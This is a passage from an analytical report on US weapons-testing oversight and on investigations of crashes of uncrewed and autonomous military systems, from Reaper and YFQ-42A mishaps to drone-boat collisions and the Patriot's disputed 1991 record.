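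Counts of the programmes on the oversight list vary. GAO recorded 265 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) said that DOT&E had removed 94 of 251 programmes in August 2025, which would leave 157. The 265 and 251 come from different dates. The gap between 173 and 157 may exist because DOT&E's full list can include highly classified programmes that would be left out of the public version. Breaking Defense presented 173 as the total before the removals, but in GAO's table it is the total after them.

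### The shorter list and the middle tier

The oversight list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024 before it fell to 173. The staff cuts do not explain all of the fall. GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, some had merged with others and some no longer existed. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. That reason is the hardest to assess from outside, because an office with a quarter of its former posts has a strong incentive to decide that a programme doesn't need oversight.

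DOT&E's criteria leave room for such judgements. A programme belongs on the list if it is very expensive, attracts strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or provides a critical combat capability. The Army's planned successor to many of its Black Hawk helicopters came off the list for operational testing, although the Army was trying to speed up the programme before testing was complete. Several satellite programmes that could become part of Golden Dome, the planned American missile-defence system, also came off the list.

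In February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list covered 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the fast purchasing route. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The law that sets out DOT&E's duties does not name middle-tier programmes, so the office can leave them off the list. DOT&E action officers worried that the military services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

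The February count does not show how much of this gap the staff cuts caused, and it isn't clear how many of the unsupervised programmes involve AI. Some, such as early prototypes that may never reach a unit, are bound to be poor candidates for a full operational test. But the middle tier also leads to fielding, and a service that fields a prototype quickly may learn about its faults from the troops who receive it.

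GAO concluded that the cuts limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight. It found a risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case of this happening. Much of the evidence for that risk came from the action officers, who know the work best but were also defending their office. The lack of a confirmed case is not very reassuring either, because a year is a short time in weapons buying and a fault that nobody tested for goes unrecorded until something goes wrong.

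### "Speed to delivery" and its critics

Hegseth argued that DOT&E duplicated other work and delayed new weapons. The services already have test commands, and the Pentagon has a separate office for developmental testing. He estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year. In November 2025 he said at the National War College that "speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", and that the Pentagon meant to accept more risk in buying weapons so that troops would face less in combat.

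That argument has some force, because troops can also die if a drone is delayed and they have to fight with something worse. Frank Kendall, Air Force Secretary under President Biden, valued DOT&E as an "honest broker", but also called it burdensome and said that scaling back its growing scope might make sense. A December 2025 GAO audit partly supported the Pentagon's impatience, finding that test policies for the major and middle-tier purchasing routes mostly did not tell programmes to involve testers early. But GAO wanted testers to join programmes sooner, which is difficult with fewer testers.

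Critics say the services will not police themselves. LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's own test centre had enough influence to get problems fixed. Zacharias suggested the cuts suited contractors and summed up the result as "no testers, no failures". He and another former official suspected that the real aim was to field systems such as Golden Dome very quickly. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on armed services committees, cited press reports that Hegseth had cut the office in retaliation for putting Golden Dome on its oversight list, but offered no direct evidence of this. Their claim that DOT&E's findings on mine-resistant vehicles saved more than 2,000 lives is also hard to check, because it does not separate lives saved by the vehicles from those saved by the improvements DOT&E prompted.

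The dispute is about how much delay DOT&E caused and how many serious faults it caught. Its reports give at least a rough idea of the faults. On the delays, Hegseth cited a "comprehensive internal review", and the Pentagon had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, took part in it. But Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to justify the cuts. The projected saving is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget proposed for 2027, so the case for the cuts depends almost entirely on reducing delays.

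### Using the contractor's data

Carroll Quade, DOT&E's acting director, wrote in the March 2026 annual report that he wants evaluators to use data from a system's whole life, including contractor tests, developmental tests and the first versions given to troops. He also wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to build diagnostic tools into software to find faults early.

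There are good reasons for this. An evaluator who sees 500 developmental flights as well as 20 operational ones knows much more about how the jet fails. Testers who join early can also catch problems while they are still cheap to fix. For software that changes every few weeks, the results of a single large test at the end would be out of date almost immediately.

If DOT&E relies on company data, the company's choices could shape the government's verdict, as TRW's selection of sensor data shaped the reviews of its missile-defence software. DOT&E's own report lists the lack of operational context in developmental testing among the limitations it has found. Company data would therefore be most useful as a complete log of trials, but DOT&E would need its own analysts to review the log, and it has far fewer than before. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should have its own repository for test data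 instead of relying on one that a contractor manages.

If testers used data from the first versions in service, troops would find faults under realistic conditions, but they would be relying on the system at the time. DOT&E says it remains committed to rigorous statistics and to checking simulations against physical tests. It plans to study how recent job losses have affected testing expertise across the department.

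### A single manager for uncrewed systems

While DOT&E was shrinking, Hegseth put one official in charge of most uncrewed and autonomous systems, including buying them. He did so in a 29 June memo, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The official reports to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reports that the portfolio includes small drones, uncrewed boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and the AI and swarming software that guides them. The Pentagon's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms.

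The services keep the largest systems, including the Air Force's uncrewed fighters, which Anduril is competing to build, and the Navy's MQ-25 and Triton aircraft. These are major programmes, so they remain clearly within DOT&E's legal remit. The small, cheap systems that go to the new manager are less likely to meet DOT&E's cost threshold, and DOT&E would supervise those below it only if it chose to.

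The manager decides whether its programmes may move from one stage of development to the next. It can stop any system from reaching troops and order the services to move money between programmes. According to DroneLife, it also oversees testing, evaluation and decisions on whether systems are ready for production. This oversight could be useful because one official can insist on common standards and reject a drone that fails, without having to persuade three services.

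But the same official has to deliver drones quickly and in large numbers, so the manager's testing would lack the independence from the programme that DOT&E's has. Hegseth also exempted the new office from hiring freezes and staff cuts. Everyone in the department must clear drone plans with the office before contacting Congress, although a memo cannot override DOT&E's legal duty to report to lawmakers. The Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the Gauntlet drone contests, will be the office's main link to industry.

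MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* adds that the office must produce an inventory of drone programmes and a plan for using its powers within 90 days. The office had no named director when the Pentagon released the memo. In August, the U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) announced a similar post for the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems, to work alongside the Pentagon's.

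### Reports that Congress and the public cannot see

By 31 July DOT&E had ended public access to all the unclassified annual reports on its website, including the latest, from March 2026. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI tools to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

Withholding the old reports protects little, even though combining many harmless-looking facts can reveal something sensitive. The reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary could already have copied them. The POGO (2026) archive, run by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, still offers the removed reports and oversight lists. Withholding future reports would have a larger effect. The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special controls.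 Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Military Times mentioned no reply in its account five days after that deadline.

Congress's 2026 spending law came with an instruction that DOT&E report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its testing work. DOT&E had not done so by May 2026 and was still analysing its workload in June. The 2026 defence policy law requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties, but Warren and Norcross say this is not happening.

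GAO made no formal recommendations but suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of middle-tier programmes. Congress could do so in the 2027 defence bill, an obvious place for such a requirement. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, including a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version eight days earlier. A version of the separate spending bill dated 15 November was still a draft before the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

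## Accident investigations of uncrewed and autonomous systems

A fault that testers miss may first appear in a crash, and investigators then have to work out the cause from whatever evidence survives. When an uncrewed aircraft crashes, its operators are usually alive to testify, but they were watching screens, perhaps on another continent, so they will have noticed less than a pilot on board would. In December 2025 an F-16 from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, lost engine power over California. According to Military Times' *‘Misaligned’ fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (2026), the pilot ejected and later told investigators that "it sounded like things were grinding", whereas a drone's crew would have had only the instrument readings.

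### From the crash to the public report

The MQ-9 Reaper is an armed drone that a pilot and a sensor operator fly by remote control. It is not fully autonomous, although it does a few things without a command, such as trying to restart a dead engine. The Air Force lost one on 31 August 2025 in a region that includes the Middle East, and the dates in its public report show how long the investigation took.

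Losing an aircraft counts as a Class A mishap, which triggers a safety board. Air Combat Command, which owns most of the Air Force's fighters and Reapers, convenes the board within days. The command's flight safety office picks members who know the type of aircraft, and the Air Force Safety Center gives them guidance and technical help.

The board then has about thirty days. It normally spends the first week to ten days examining the crash site and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks working out its findings and recommendations. It then presents its conclusions to the convening authority, who can accept them or order more work. A safety board can move this fast partly because its burden of proof is low. If a part probably failed, the board can recommend that mechanics check the same part on other aircraft without first proving the failure to a legal standard.

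The legal board, which writes the public report, works far more slowly. The command's deputy commander appointed Colonel Brian Desautels as its president on 1 December 2025, three months after the August crash. A lawyer, a Reaper pilot, a maintenance specialist and a recorder assisted him. He signed the report on 6 August 2026, and the command published it a week later, 347 days after the crash, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026). The Air Force calls this type of investigation "abbreviated". It is not public whether the safety board met its thirty-day limit.

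A legal board gives its opinion on the cause of a crash by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the cause it names is more likely than not to be correct. American law bars courts from treating that opinion as evidence, so anyone who sues over the crash has to prove the cause by other means.

The press had not covered the crash before the report came out, according to *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026). Safety investigators may have warned Reaper units within weeks, but outsiders could not have asked about the crash because they did not know it had happened.

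### A wire that nobody examined

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the August crash reconstructs the failure almost second by second. The Reaper was flying back to base after nearly 19 hours in the air when its recorded fuel flow jumped from 163 to 280 pounds an hour and the engine immediately stopped producing power. Five seconds later the aircraft tried to restart the engine automatically, but this and a second automatic attempt failed. The crew, working from a base in South Dakota, then tried to restart it manually.

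A liaison officer told the Reaper's crew to land as softly as possible to preserve the aircraft. They chose a flat, isolated area, but the landing gear collapsed on impact. The aircraft was still carrying weapons. American forces removed its sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site, so investigators never examined the engine or tested its fluids.

The board relied on data logs, maintenance records, video and testimony. The logs show two automatic restart attempts and one manual attempt. A second manual attempt is known from testimony. General Atomics, which builds the Reaper, analysed the logs for the board.

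The board's explanation has three steps, and the evidence weakens with each one. First, the engine lost its fuel supply while the tanks still held fuel, which the logs support well. Second, the supply stopped because a shutoff valve closed without a command. When General Atomics suddenly closed such a valve in its laboratory, it produced the same spike in fuel flow. Third, the valve closed because a wire inside the fuel control unit had rubbed against the casing, and the damaged wire sent a stray voltage to the valve. For this last step, the board had only evidence from other units. General Atomics knew of similar wires that had rubbed through, and Honeywell, which supplies the engine, had once seen a wire short-circuit and spark during a test.

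The report's descriptions also leave some doubt about the laboratory match. In one passage the fuel flow settled at 235 pounds an hour after the spike, and in another it fell to zero. The report places the shutoff valve inside the fuel control unit in one passage and upstream of it in another. These may be drafting slips, but they matter because the match is the best evidence for the second step.

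The report's technical sections say that the wire "likely" failed. Desautels's formal finding omits "likely", and the command's press release names the wire as the cause without qualification. "More likely than not" is a fair standard for a legal board, but a reader who sees only the press release would think that someone had found a damaged wire.

If the wreck had been available, a technician could have removed the fuel control unit's cover and inspected the wire. The wire's condition might also have shown when the damage began. The timing matters because Honeywell had fitted the unit to this engine only recently, in April 2025, after finding that the previous unit's log card was missing. Honeywell's standard inspection does not include removing the top cover, so it could have missed an existing fault. Without the wire, the board could not tell whether the fault arose in Honeywell's workshop,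 during shipping or in flight.

### The Reaper lost at sea

Another Reaper had crashed into the Mediterranean eight months earlier, on 16 December 2024. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025), its engine lost all torque within a second at cruising altitude. The crew glided the aircraft for more than 20 minutes before ditching it in the sea, and it was not recovered.

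General Atomics again analysed the logs. Two instruments had accurately reported different engine speeds, which is possible only if the propeller has come loose from the engine, and this pointed to the coupling between them. General Atomics thought that a small retaining ring in the coupling had most likely worn out, because such rings had a history of failing. But this ring had run for only about half of the 3,000 hours after which Honeywell replaces it.

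The board's president, Colonel Rick Schuessler, accepted that the coupling had failed but would not name the ring as the definitive cause, because nobody could examine it. His report also considered other possible causes, including a bearing with a record of failures and four other parts of the gearbox, and explained why he thought each was unlikely.

| | December 2024 crash | August 2025 crash |
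|---|---|---|
| Value of the aircraft lost | $13.2 million | $23.6 million |
| Legal board appointed | Day 81 | Day 92 |
| President signs the report | Day 206 | Day 340 |
| Parts examined | None | None |
| Who analysed the logs | General Atomics | General Atomics |
| Cause the president named | A failure somewhere in the coupling | A rubbed wire in the fuel control unit |

Both presidents applied the same standard of proof, and each had a suspect part with a known history. Schuessler declined to blame the part, but Desautels concluded that a wire was at fault. Desautels's board also had a laboratory test of the valve, but it did not show why the valve closed. Schuessler's report gives readers a better idea of what the investigators knew, partly because it discusses rival explanations, which the August report does not do in any detail.

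In both cases, analysis of the flight logs by General Atomics, which made the aircraft, pointed to parts of an engine supplied by another company. The readings fit that explanation, so it may well be right. Neither report mentions an analysis of the logs by anyone without a stake in the answer.

Having the wreckage does not guarantee a full explanation. In the F-16 case, investigators examined the engine and found that three small vanes inside it had turned out of position, which disturbed the airflow until two blades broke from fatigue. They could not say why the vanes had turned. They also found that objects had damaged the engine in 2021, when it was in another aircraft, and learned from maintenance records that nobody had inspected its core afterwards.

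### What General Atomics said about the YFQ-42A

The Reaper accident boards depended on General Atomics for analysis, but the Air Force wrote the reports. When the company's newest aircraft crashed in 2026, almost everything the public learned about the cause came from the company.

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet meant to fly beside crewed fighters. General Atomics built it for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, where it competes with Anduril's Fury. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after taking off from General Atomics' own airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. In its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), published the same day, General Atomics said that it was investigating the root cause and that speculation would be premature. The statement also described these flights as part of an "operational test and evaluation program", although operational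 tests normally involve ordinary military users and these flights took off from a company site.

On 21 May, General Atomics attributed the mishap to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, the point at which it balances (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). An autopilot needs both numbers to judge how far to move the control surfaces, because the same movement pitches a tail-heavy jet more sharply than a nose-heavy one. By then the company was describing a joint review with the Air Force. A spokesperson said that flights had resumed the day before (Defense One, *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*, 2026), which makes the pause 44 days long.

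| | General Atomics | The Air Force's statement to reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | The company at first, then a joint review | Refers to a response by both |
| Cause | The autopilot's miscalculation | None named |
| Repair | Software changes, endorsed by unnamed "technical authorities" | "Cleared" the aircraft to fly |
| Lesson | Setbacks teach more than successes | Accepting risk in testing was right |

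Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who is in charge of buying the Air Force's fighters, spoke for the service in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. He says that the crash "validates our approach" of taking risks in testing instead of in operations, and that the team had "pushed the envelope". The first claim is reasonable and resembles Anduril's defence of its own test failures. The second is harder to accept. A jet that crashes just after take-off because it was using the wrong figure for its own weight doesn't sound as if it was at the limit of its abilities, though the plan for the flight is not public.

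The company also did not explain how the miscalculation happened. The software may have contained a wrong formula, a sensor may have given a wrong reading, or someone may have loaded the wrong figure before the flight. A code change would fully fix only the first problem. General Atomics' president, David Alexander, told Aviation Week (*General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, 2026) that the fault came from a new high-performance autopilot developed for this aircraft, which had first flown only in August 2025.

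The YFQ-42A crash was quickly described online as an AI accident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), which is marked as AI-generated, attributes the crash to a malfunction of the AI system "or its integration". *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, explains that the autopilot, which handles basic flight, is separate from the "AI pilot" that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing to carry out manoeuvres. A count of AI accidents based on such a database would include this crash, although nothing public suggests that the AI pilot played any part.

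No report on the crash appears to be public, but one may still come. In January 2023 a contractor crashed a Reaper on loan from the Air Force, and an accident report followed some 14 months later (Hadley, 2024, *Contractor Crashed MQ-9 on Loan from Air Force in 2023*). If an inquiry into the YFQ-42A took as long as the two Reaper inquiries, its report would appear between November 2026 and March 2027. The Air Force may not have to hold an inquiry, though, because looser rules apply to a jet it has not yet accepted from the manufacturer, and neither side identified this jet's owner in its statement.

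The Air Force bought the aircraft without waiting for a public report on the crash. By 18 June, it had given production contracts to both General Atomics and Anduril, according to *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026). That was about ten weeks after the crash, less time than Air Combat Command took to appoint a legal board for either Reaper. The buyers presumably saw the results of the joint review, while outsiders have the company's one-sentence explanation and the Air Force's statement that the aircraft was fit to fly.

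### Two drone-boat accidents in 2025

General Atomics built both the airframe and the autopilot of the jet that crashed. At least three companies had products in the 2025 tests in which Navy drone boats had accidents, and none has publicly explained what went wrong.

On 23 June, a support boat off California was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The Navy ended the test early and asked the Coast Guard and local harbour patrols to help with the rescue, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The captain declined medical attention.

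In a separate test the next month, a drone boat made by Saronic, a rival company, stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a BlackSea boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and checked the location and the boat's identification number, but the videos don't show why the BlackSea boat failed to stop or turn.

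One unnamed person with direct knowledge gave the fullest account of the causes, in the version of the story carried by TRT World. The person blamed both accidents on a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* reports a more specific human error in the June accident, in which someone sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

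The two accounts are compatible. A person may have sent the wrong command, and the software may have executed it even though the boat was under tow. It has not been made public whether the boat could detect that it was being towed.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controls some of the boats. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the pause, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about it. L3Harris declined to discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product. The timing suggests that officials suspected the software but doesn't prove it, because the Navy's whole drone-boat office was under review at the time.

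The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic all declined to comment on the accidents, and no official report on either appears to be public. If the fault lay in the communication between two companies' programs, each company's logs would record only its own side of the exchange. BlackSea's might show that a command arrived, and L3Harris's might show that its software never sent one. An investigator would need both sets of logs, with synchronized timestamps. A boat at 35 knots covers about nine metres in half a second, so a small difference between clocks could reverse the apparent order of a command and a turn.

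### An injury below the Army's threshold

The military decides how closely to investigate an accident by how much harm it caused, so some accidents never reach a central investigator. The Air Force sorts mishaps into five classes, and the size and make-up of the safety board depend on the class. Class B starts at $600,000 of damage or a permanent partial disability, Class C at $60,000 and Class D at $25,000, and Class E covers anything below that.

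The Army has a similar cut-off, and an accident at Fort Polk in Louisiana fell below it. A Special Forces soldier was troubleshooting a drone indoors and trying to disconnect a small explosive charge from it when the charge went off. He had a concussion and cuts to his arm and face, and soon returned to duty. CBS News reported the accident in *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards*, having obtained a memo on it by a civilian explosives-safety specialist at the base. The Army's Combat Readiness Center, which is responsible for accident prevention across the service, told CBS that nobody had asked it to investigate, and that an incident must involve a death, a permanent injury or a certain cost in damaged equipment to meet the cut-off.

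The specialist's memo suggests the accident deserved a closer look. He thought static electricity or radio energy might have set off the charge, possibly because a loose relay switch let current into the drone's carbon-fibre frame. If so, other units that attach charges to similar drones may face the same danger. The charge was a training device that imitates battlefield explosions, and the Army had not given it a "full material release", the formal finding that an item is safe to use as intended.

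He also wrote that the Pentagon was in such a rush over drones that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". Colonel Allie Scott of the Army's special operations command confirmed the memo was authentic but said the comments appeared to be his opinion and not based in fact. One accident can't show whether the whole department is ignoring safety principles, but engineers could test his suspicion about the relay on an identical drone.

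Central investigators can't examine every minor injury, so they need a threshold. But if the threshold is based on harm, which failures they examine depends partly on luck. Suppose a faulty relay sets off charges at random and one detonation in 20 kills someone. On average, 19 soldiers would escape with lesser injuries before the first death, and the centre might hear of none of them. The centre is also more likely to miss failures of cheap drones, because destroying one does little damage in dollars.

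### Evidence from learned software

Investigators who recover a broken relay or wire after an accident can usually examine it. Learned software, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out every rule, may cause an accident and leave nothing broken. Suppose an uncrewed jet turns and hits its crewed partner, and every part that mechanics recover still works. The investigators then have to find out what data the software received, what it computed from that data, and what it did as a result.

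| Evidence | What it can settle | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, settings and supporting code | Whether the software that flew was the software that passed the tests | The company overwrites it with the next update |
| Raw sensor data | What the software had to work with | The recorder keeps only compressed video |
| Time-stamped outputs and commands | Whether the model, another program or a person made the decision | Separate systems keep separate clocks |
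| A working simulator | Whether a different input would have changed the decision | Only the manufacturer can run it |

Storage is a practical obstacle. One high-definition colour camera at 30 frames a second produces about 670 gigabytes of raw data an hour, or almost 13 terabytes over a flight as long as the Reaper's. A designer will probably keep only the last few minutes, or only the frames around events that the software marks as unusual. The second option is risky because if the model mistakes a fighter for a cloud, the software would not mark those frames as unusual and they would not be saved.

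Investigators also need a record that survives the crash. The Mediterranean Reaper sank, but investigators could follow its last 23 minutes because it had been sending data to its crew. An autonomous jet may have to fly with its radio silent or jammed. It would then need a crash-proof recorder on board, and somebody would have to recover that recorder from the wreck, but neither Reaper investigation recovered a wreck.

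Once the evidence is secured, investigators can replay the flight by feeding the recorded sensor data into the same version of the model and checking that it makes the same mistake. Then they change one thing at a time. If the model recognises the jet's partner once they remove the sun's glare from the images, glare was probably necessary for the error. General Atomics did something similar when it closed a fuel valve in its laboratory. Like the valve test, a replay can show that a condition is enough to produce the failure, but not that the condition was present on the day.

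The model was vulnerable to glare because of how it was trained. To find the specific cause, investigators would need the training data and earlier test records. The manufacturer usually holds both, and a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to hand them over unless its contract requires it.

### Why a second run may go differently

A replay often fails to reproduce the original decision exactly, even when investigators have the right version of the model. One reason is that computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The processors that run large models don't always add in the same order. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it could change the decision if, for example, the software acts whenever its confidence exceeds 50% and its original confidence was 50.0001%.

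Timing is probably a more common reason that a failure can't be reproduced. On the aircraft, a busy or overheated processor may have dropped two frames of video or received a radar reading late. A laboratory computer running nothing else receives everything on time, so the failure doesn't recur. Some systems are also random by design. Language models often pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce different advice. The adviser's stored notes may also have changed since the accident.

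Replaying movement is also difficult because the recording contains only the camera images from the real flight. If the replayed jet turns one degree less than the real one did, its next image should show a slightly different sky. From then on, investigators need a simulator to generate the missing images, and they have to trust that those images are accurate.

One replay without an error does not rule out a software fault. If the software makes the error in 2% of replays, investigators would need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A manufacturer that runs one replay and reports that it could not reproduce the fault has therefore shown very little. Investigators need enough time with the software to run that many replays, and they should report how many they ran and how many failed.

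### Looking beyond the broken part

Sometimes investigators find no faulty component because each one did what its designers intended. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a theory of accidents, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), around such cases. She set it out in a 2004 paper and in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

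STAMP treats safety as a matter of control, while older models treat an accident as a chain of events that investigators trace back to a broken part or a human mistake. In STAMP, anyone or anything that controls part of a system, such as an autopilot, a pilot, a maintenance office or a regulator, gives commands, receives feedback and acts on a model of what it controls. Accidents can happen when that model is wrong, when feedback doesn't arrive, or when nobody is responsible for enforcing a safety limit.

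The YFQ-42A fits this description well. If General Atomics' account is right, the autopilot had incorrect data about its own aircraft, and its commands may have been sensible for a jet of the weight it had calculated. An investigator using STAMP would ask where the data came from, whether the autopilot could have detected that the jet was not responding as expected, who approved the flight, and what simulations they had seen. If the simulator took its weight figure from the same source as the autopilot, the simulations would have repeated the error rather than revealed it.

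Leveson's best-known military example is from 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. The fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi aircraft. The helicopters were sending the wrong identification code for the area because nobody had told their crews that a different one applied there. A second electronic check also failed, and investigators never established why. The crew of a radar plane that was supposed to coordinate the aircraft did not warn the fighters. Replacing a part or punishing one pilot would have left most of these problems in place.

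The Air Force's boards already look beyond broken parts to some extent, using a Pentagon list of human factors that covers individual acts, the conditions that led to them, supervision and the wider organisation. The August 2025 Reaper report cited three items from the list: an automated system that created a hazard, inadequate planning or briefing, and unclear or inadequate written guidance. It didn't explain which facts supported each one, and elsewhere it found no evidence that planning or maintenance procedures had contributed. The "automated system" item also covers the design of ordinary aircraft parts, so citing it doesn't mean that a software decision was at fault. The December 2024 board used the same list and found no human factors.

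A STAMP analysis would connect such items to decisions that someone could change. The report on the August Reaper already contains the facts for one. Most Air Force aircraft need a check flight after an engine change before they return to normal work, but Reapers don't. This one went straight out on a 19-hour mission, and the crew did not know that its engine was newly installed. The board noted all this and concluded that everyone had followed the procedures. An analyst using Leveson's approach would ask why the Air Force thought those procedures were good enough.

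But a check flight might not have helped, because the engine ran normally for more than 18 hours before it failed. A test flight of an hour or two would almost certainly have gone well. STAMP is good for finding factors like the missing check flight, but investigators still have to work out which ones mattered. Critics also complain that the method has no natural stopping point, since analysts can always look at a higher level of management, and that two analysts can diagram the same organisation differently. Most of the evidence for STAMP comes from case studies in which analysts found more factors than the original investigators. These studies are not evidence that acting on the extra factors prevents more accidents.

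STAMP also suits a safety board better than a legal one. A legal board has to say what probably caused the crash, and that can't be read off a diagram of many imperfect controls. A safety board is trying to prevent the next crash, and can recommend changes to several controls at once.

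## Combat records: the Patriot missile in 1991 and 2003

A war gives investigators many more events to explain than a crash does, in conditions that no test range can reproduce. Companies also advertise their weapons' combat records. RTX, which makes the Patriot air-defence system, calls it the "only combat-proven" weapon of its kind, according to POGO's *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*. A buyer can conclude from that phrase only that armies have used the Patriot in war. To find out how often it worked, investigators have to establish what happened each time it fired. The Army, the manufacturer and outside physicists argued about that for nearly a decade after the 1991 Gulf War.

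The US Army deployed the Patriot in 1982 to shoot down aircraft. A battery has one radar, eight launchers and a control station, where a crew works with a computer that tracks targets and guides the interceptors. The crew can approve each launch or let the computer launch on its own, which makes the Patriot an autonomous system. In the late 1980s engineers changed the software and the warhead so that it could also attack short-range ballistic missiles. The interceptor used in 1991 exploded near its target and sprayed it with metal pellets. Some pellets had to hit the incoming missile's warhead, because a damaged missile with a working warhead still explodes when it lands.

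### From 100% to 59%

Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January and February 1991. About 80 landed in or near the two countries, and Patriots engaged about 44 of them, meaning that batteries fired at least one interceptor at each, whatever the result. Official estimates of the success rate fell for more than a year, according to *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1992) and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999).

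| Figure | Who gave it, and when | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Officials, during the war | Scuds destroyed |
| 96% | The Army, March 1991 | Successful engagements (45 of 47) |
| 69% | The Army, May 1991 | Successful engagements |
| 59% | The Army, April 1992 | Successful engagements (about 26 of 44) |
| 52% | The Army, April 1992 | Scud warheads destroyed |
| 25% | The Army, April 1992 | Warheads destroyed, with "high confidence" |
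| 9% | GAO, September 1992 | Warheads destroyed, with strong evidence |

Press reports from 1992 fit the table, though their numbers look different. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that the Army cut its claim from more than 80% to 70% for Saudi Arabia, and from 50% to 40% for Israel. There were about 28 engagements over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel, so the combined rate fell from 69% to 59%.

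The Army also defined success broadly. Its 26 successes included four in which the warhead reached the ground but the Army believed a Patriot had pushed it off course or weakened the explosion. The Los Angeles Times (1992) argued that only the number of destroyed warheads really mattered, since an intact one can devastate whatever it lands on.

GAO then looked at the roughly 11 engagements in which the Army had high confidence that it had destroyed the warhead. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence for four of these Scuds, about 9% of all engagements, such as a recovered Scud containing Patriot fragments or radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. For the other seven, or 16%, the Army could show only that an interceptor had come close and that nobody had reported damage on the ground.

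The 9% is the share of kills that the Army could document well, not an estimate of the Patriot's success rate. The House committee accepted that the true number might be higher but had doubts even about the best-documented cases. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service applied the Army's own method to its first set of data and could support only one destroyed warhead. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Estimates for the whole war therefore ranged from about one to 26 successes out of 44.

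### Why the evidence was so thin

Many air-defence radars have built-in recorders, but the Patriot's did not. Portable recorders were available, but GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) reports that American commanders decided against them because they feared a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders attached recorders to some of their Patriots, but only late in the war, and the recorders collected little data. Crews could also print some tracking data by pressing a button, but they did not do so routinely.

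Without recordings, the Army had to rely on what crews saw on their screens and what searchers found on the ground. The computer displayed a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the target should have been, even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance at which the pellets were likely to work. The modified Scuds also tended to break up as they fell, which filled the radar picture with debris. At least 45% of the 158 interceptors fired in the war went after debris or false targets.

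The ground search in Saudi Arabia depended heavily on one Army engineer, who worked there for five days in February and 19 in March. He reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, by which time people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. His report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements, and in it he assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead unless someone had found damage. Many Scuds came down in the desert or the sea, where nobody would have found damage.

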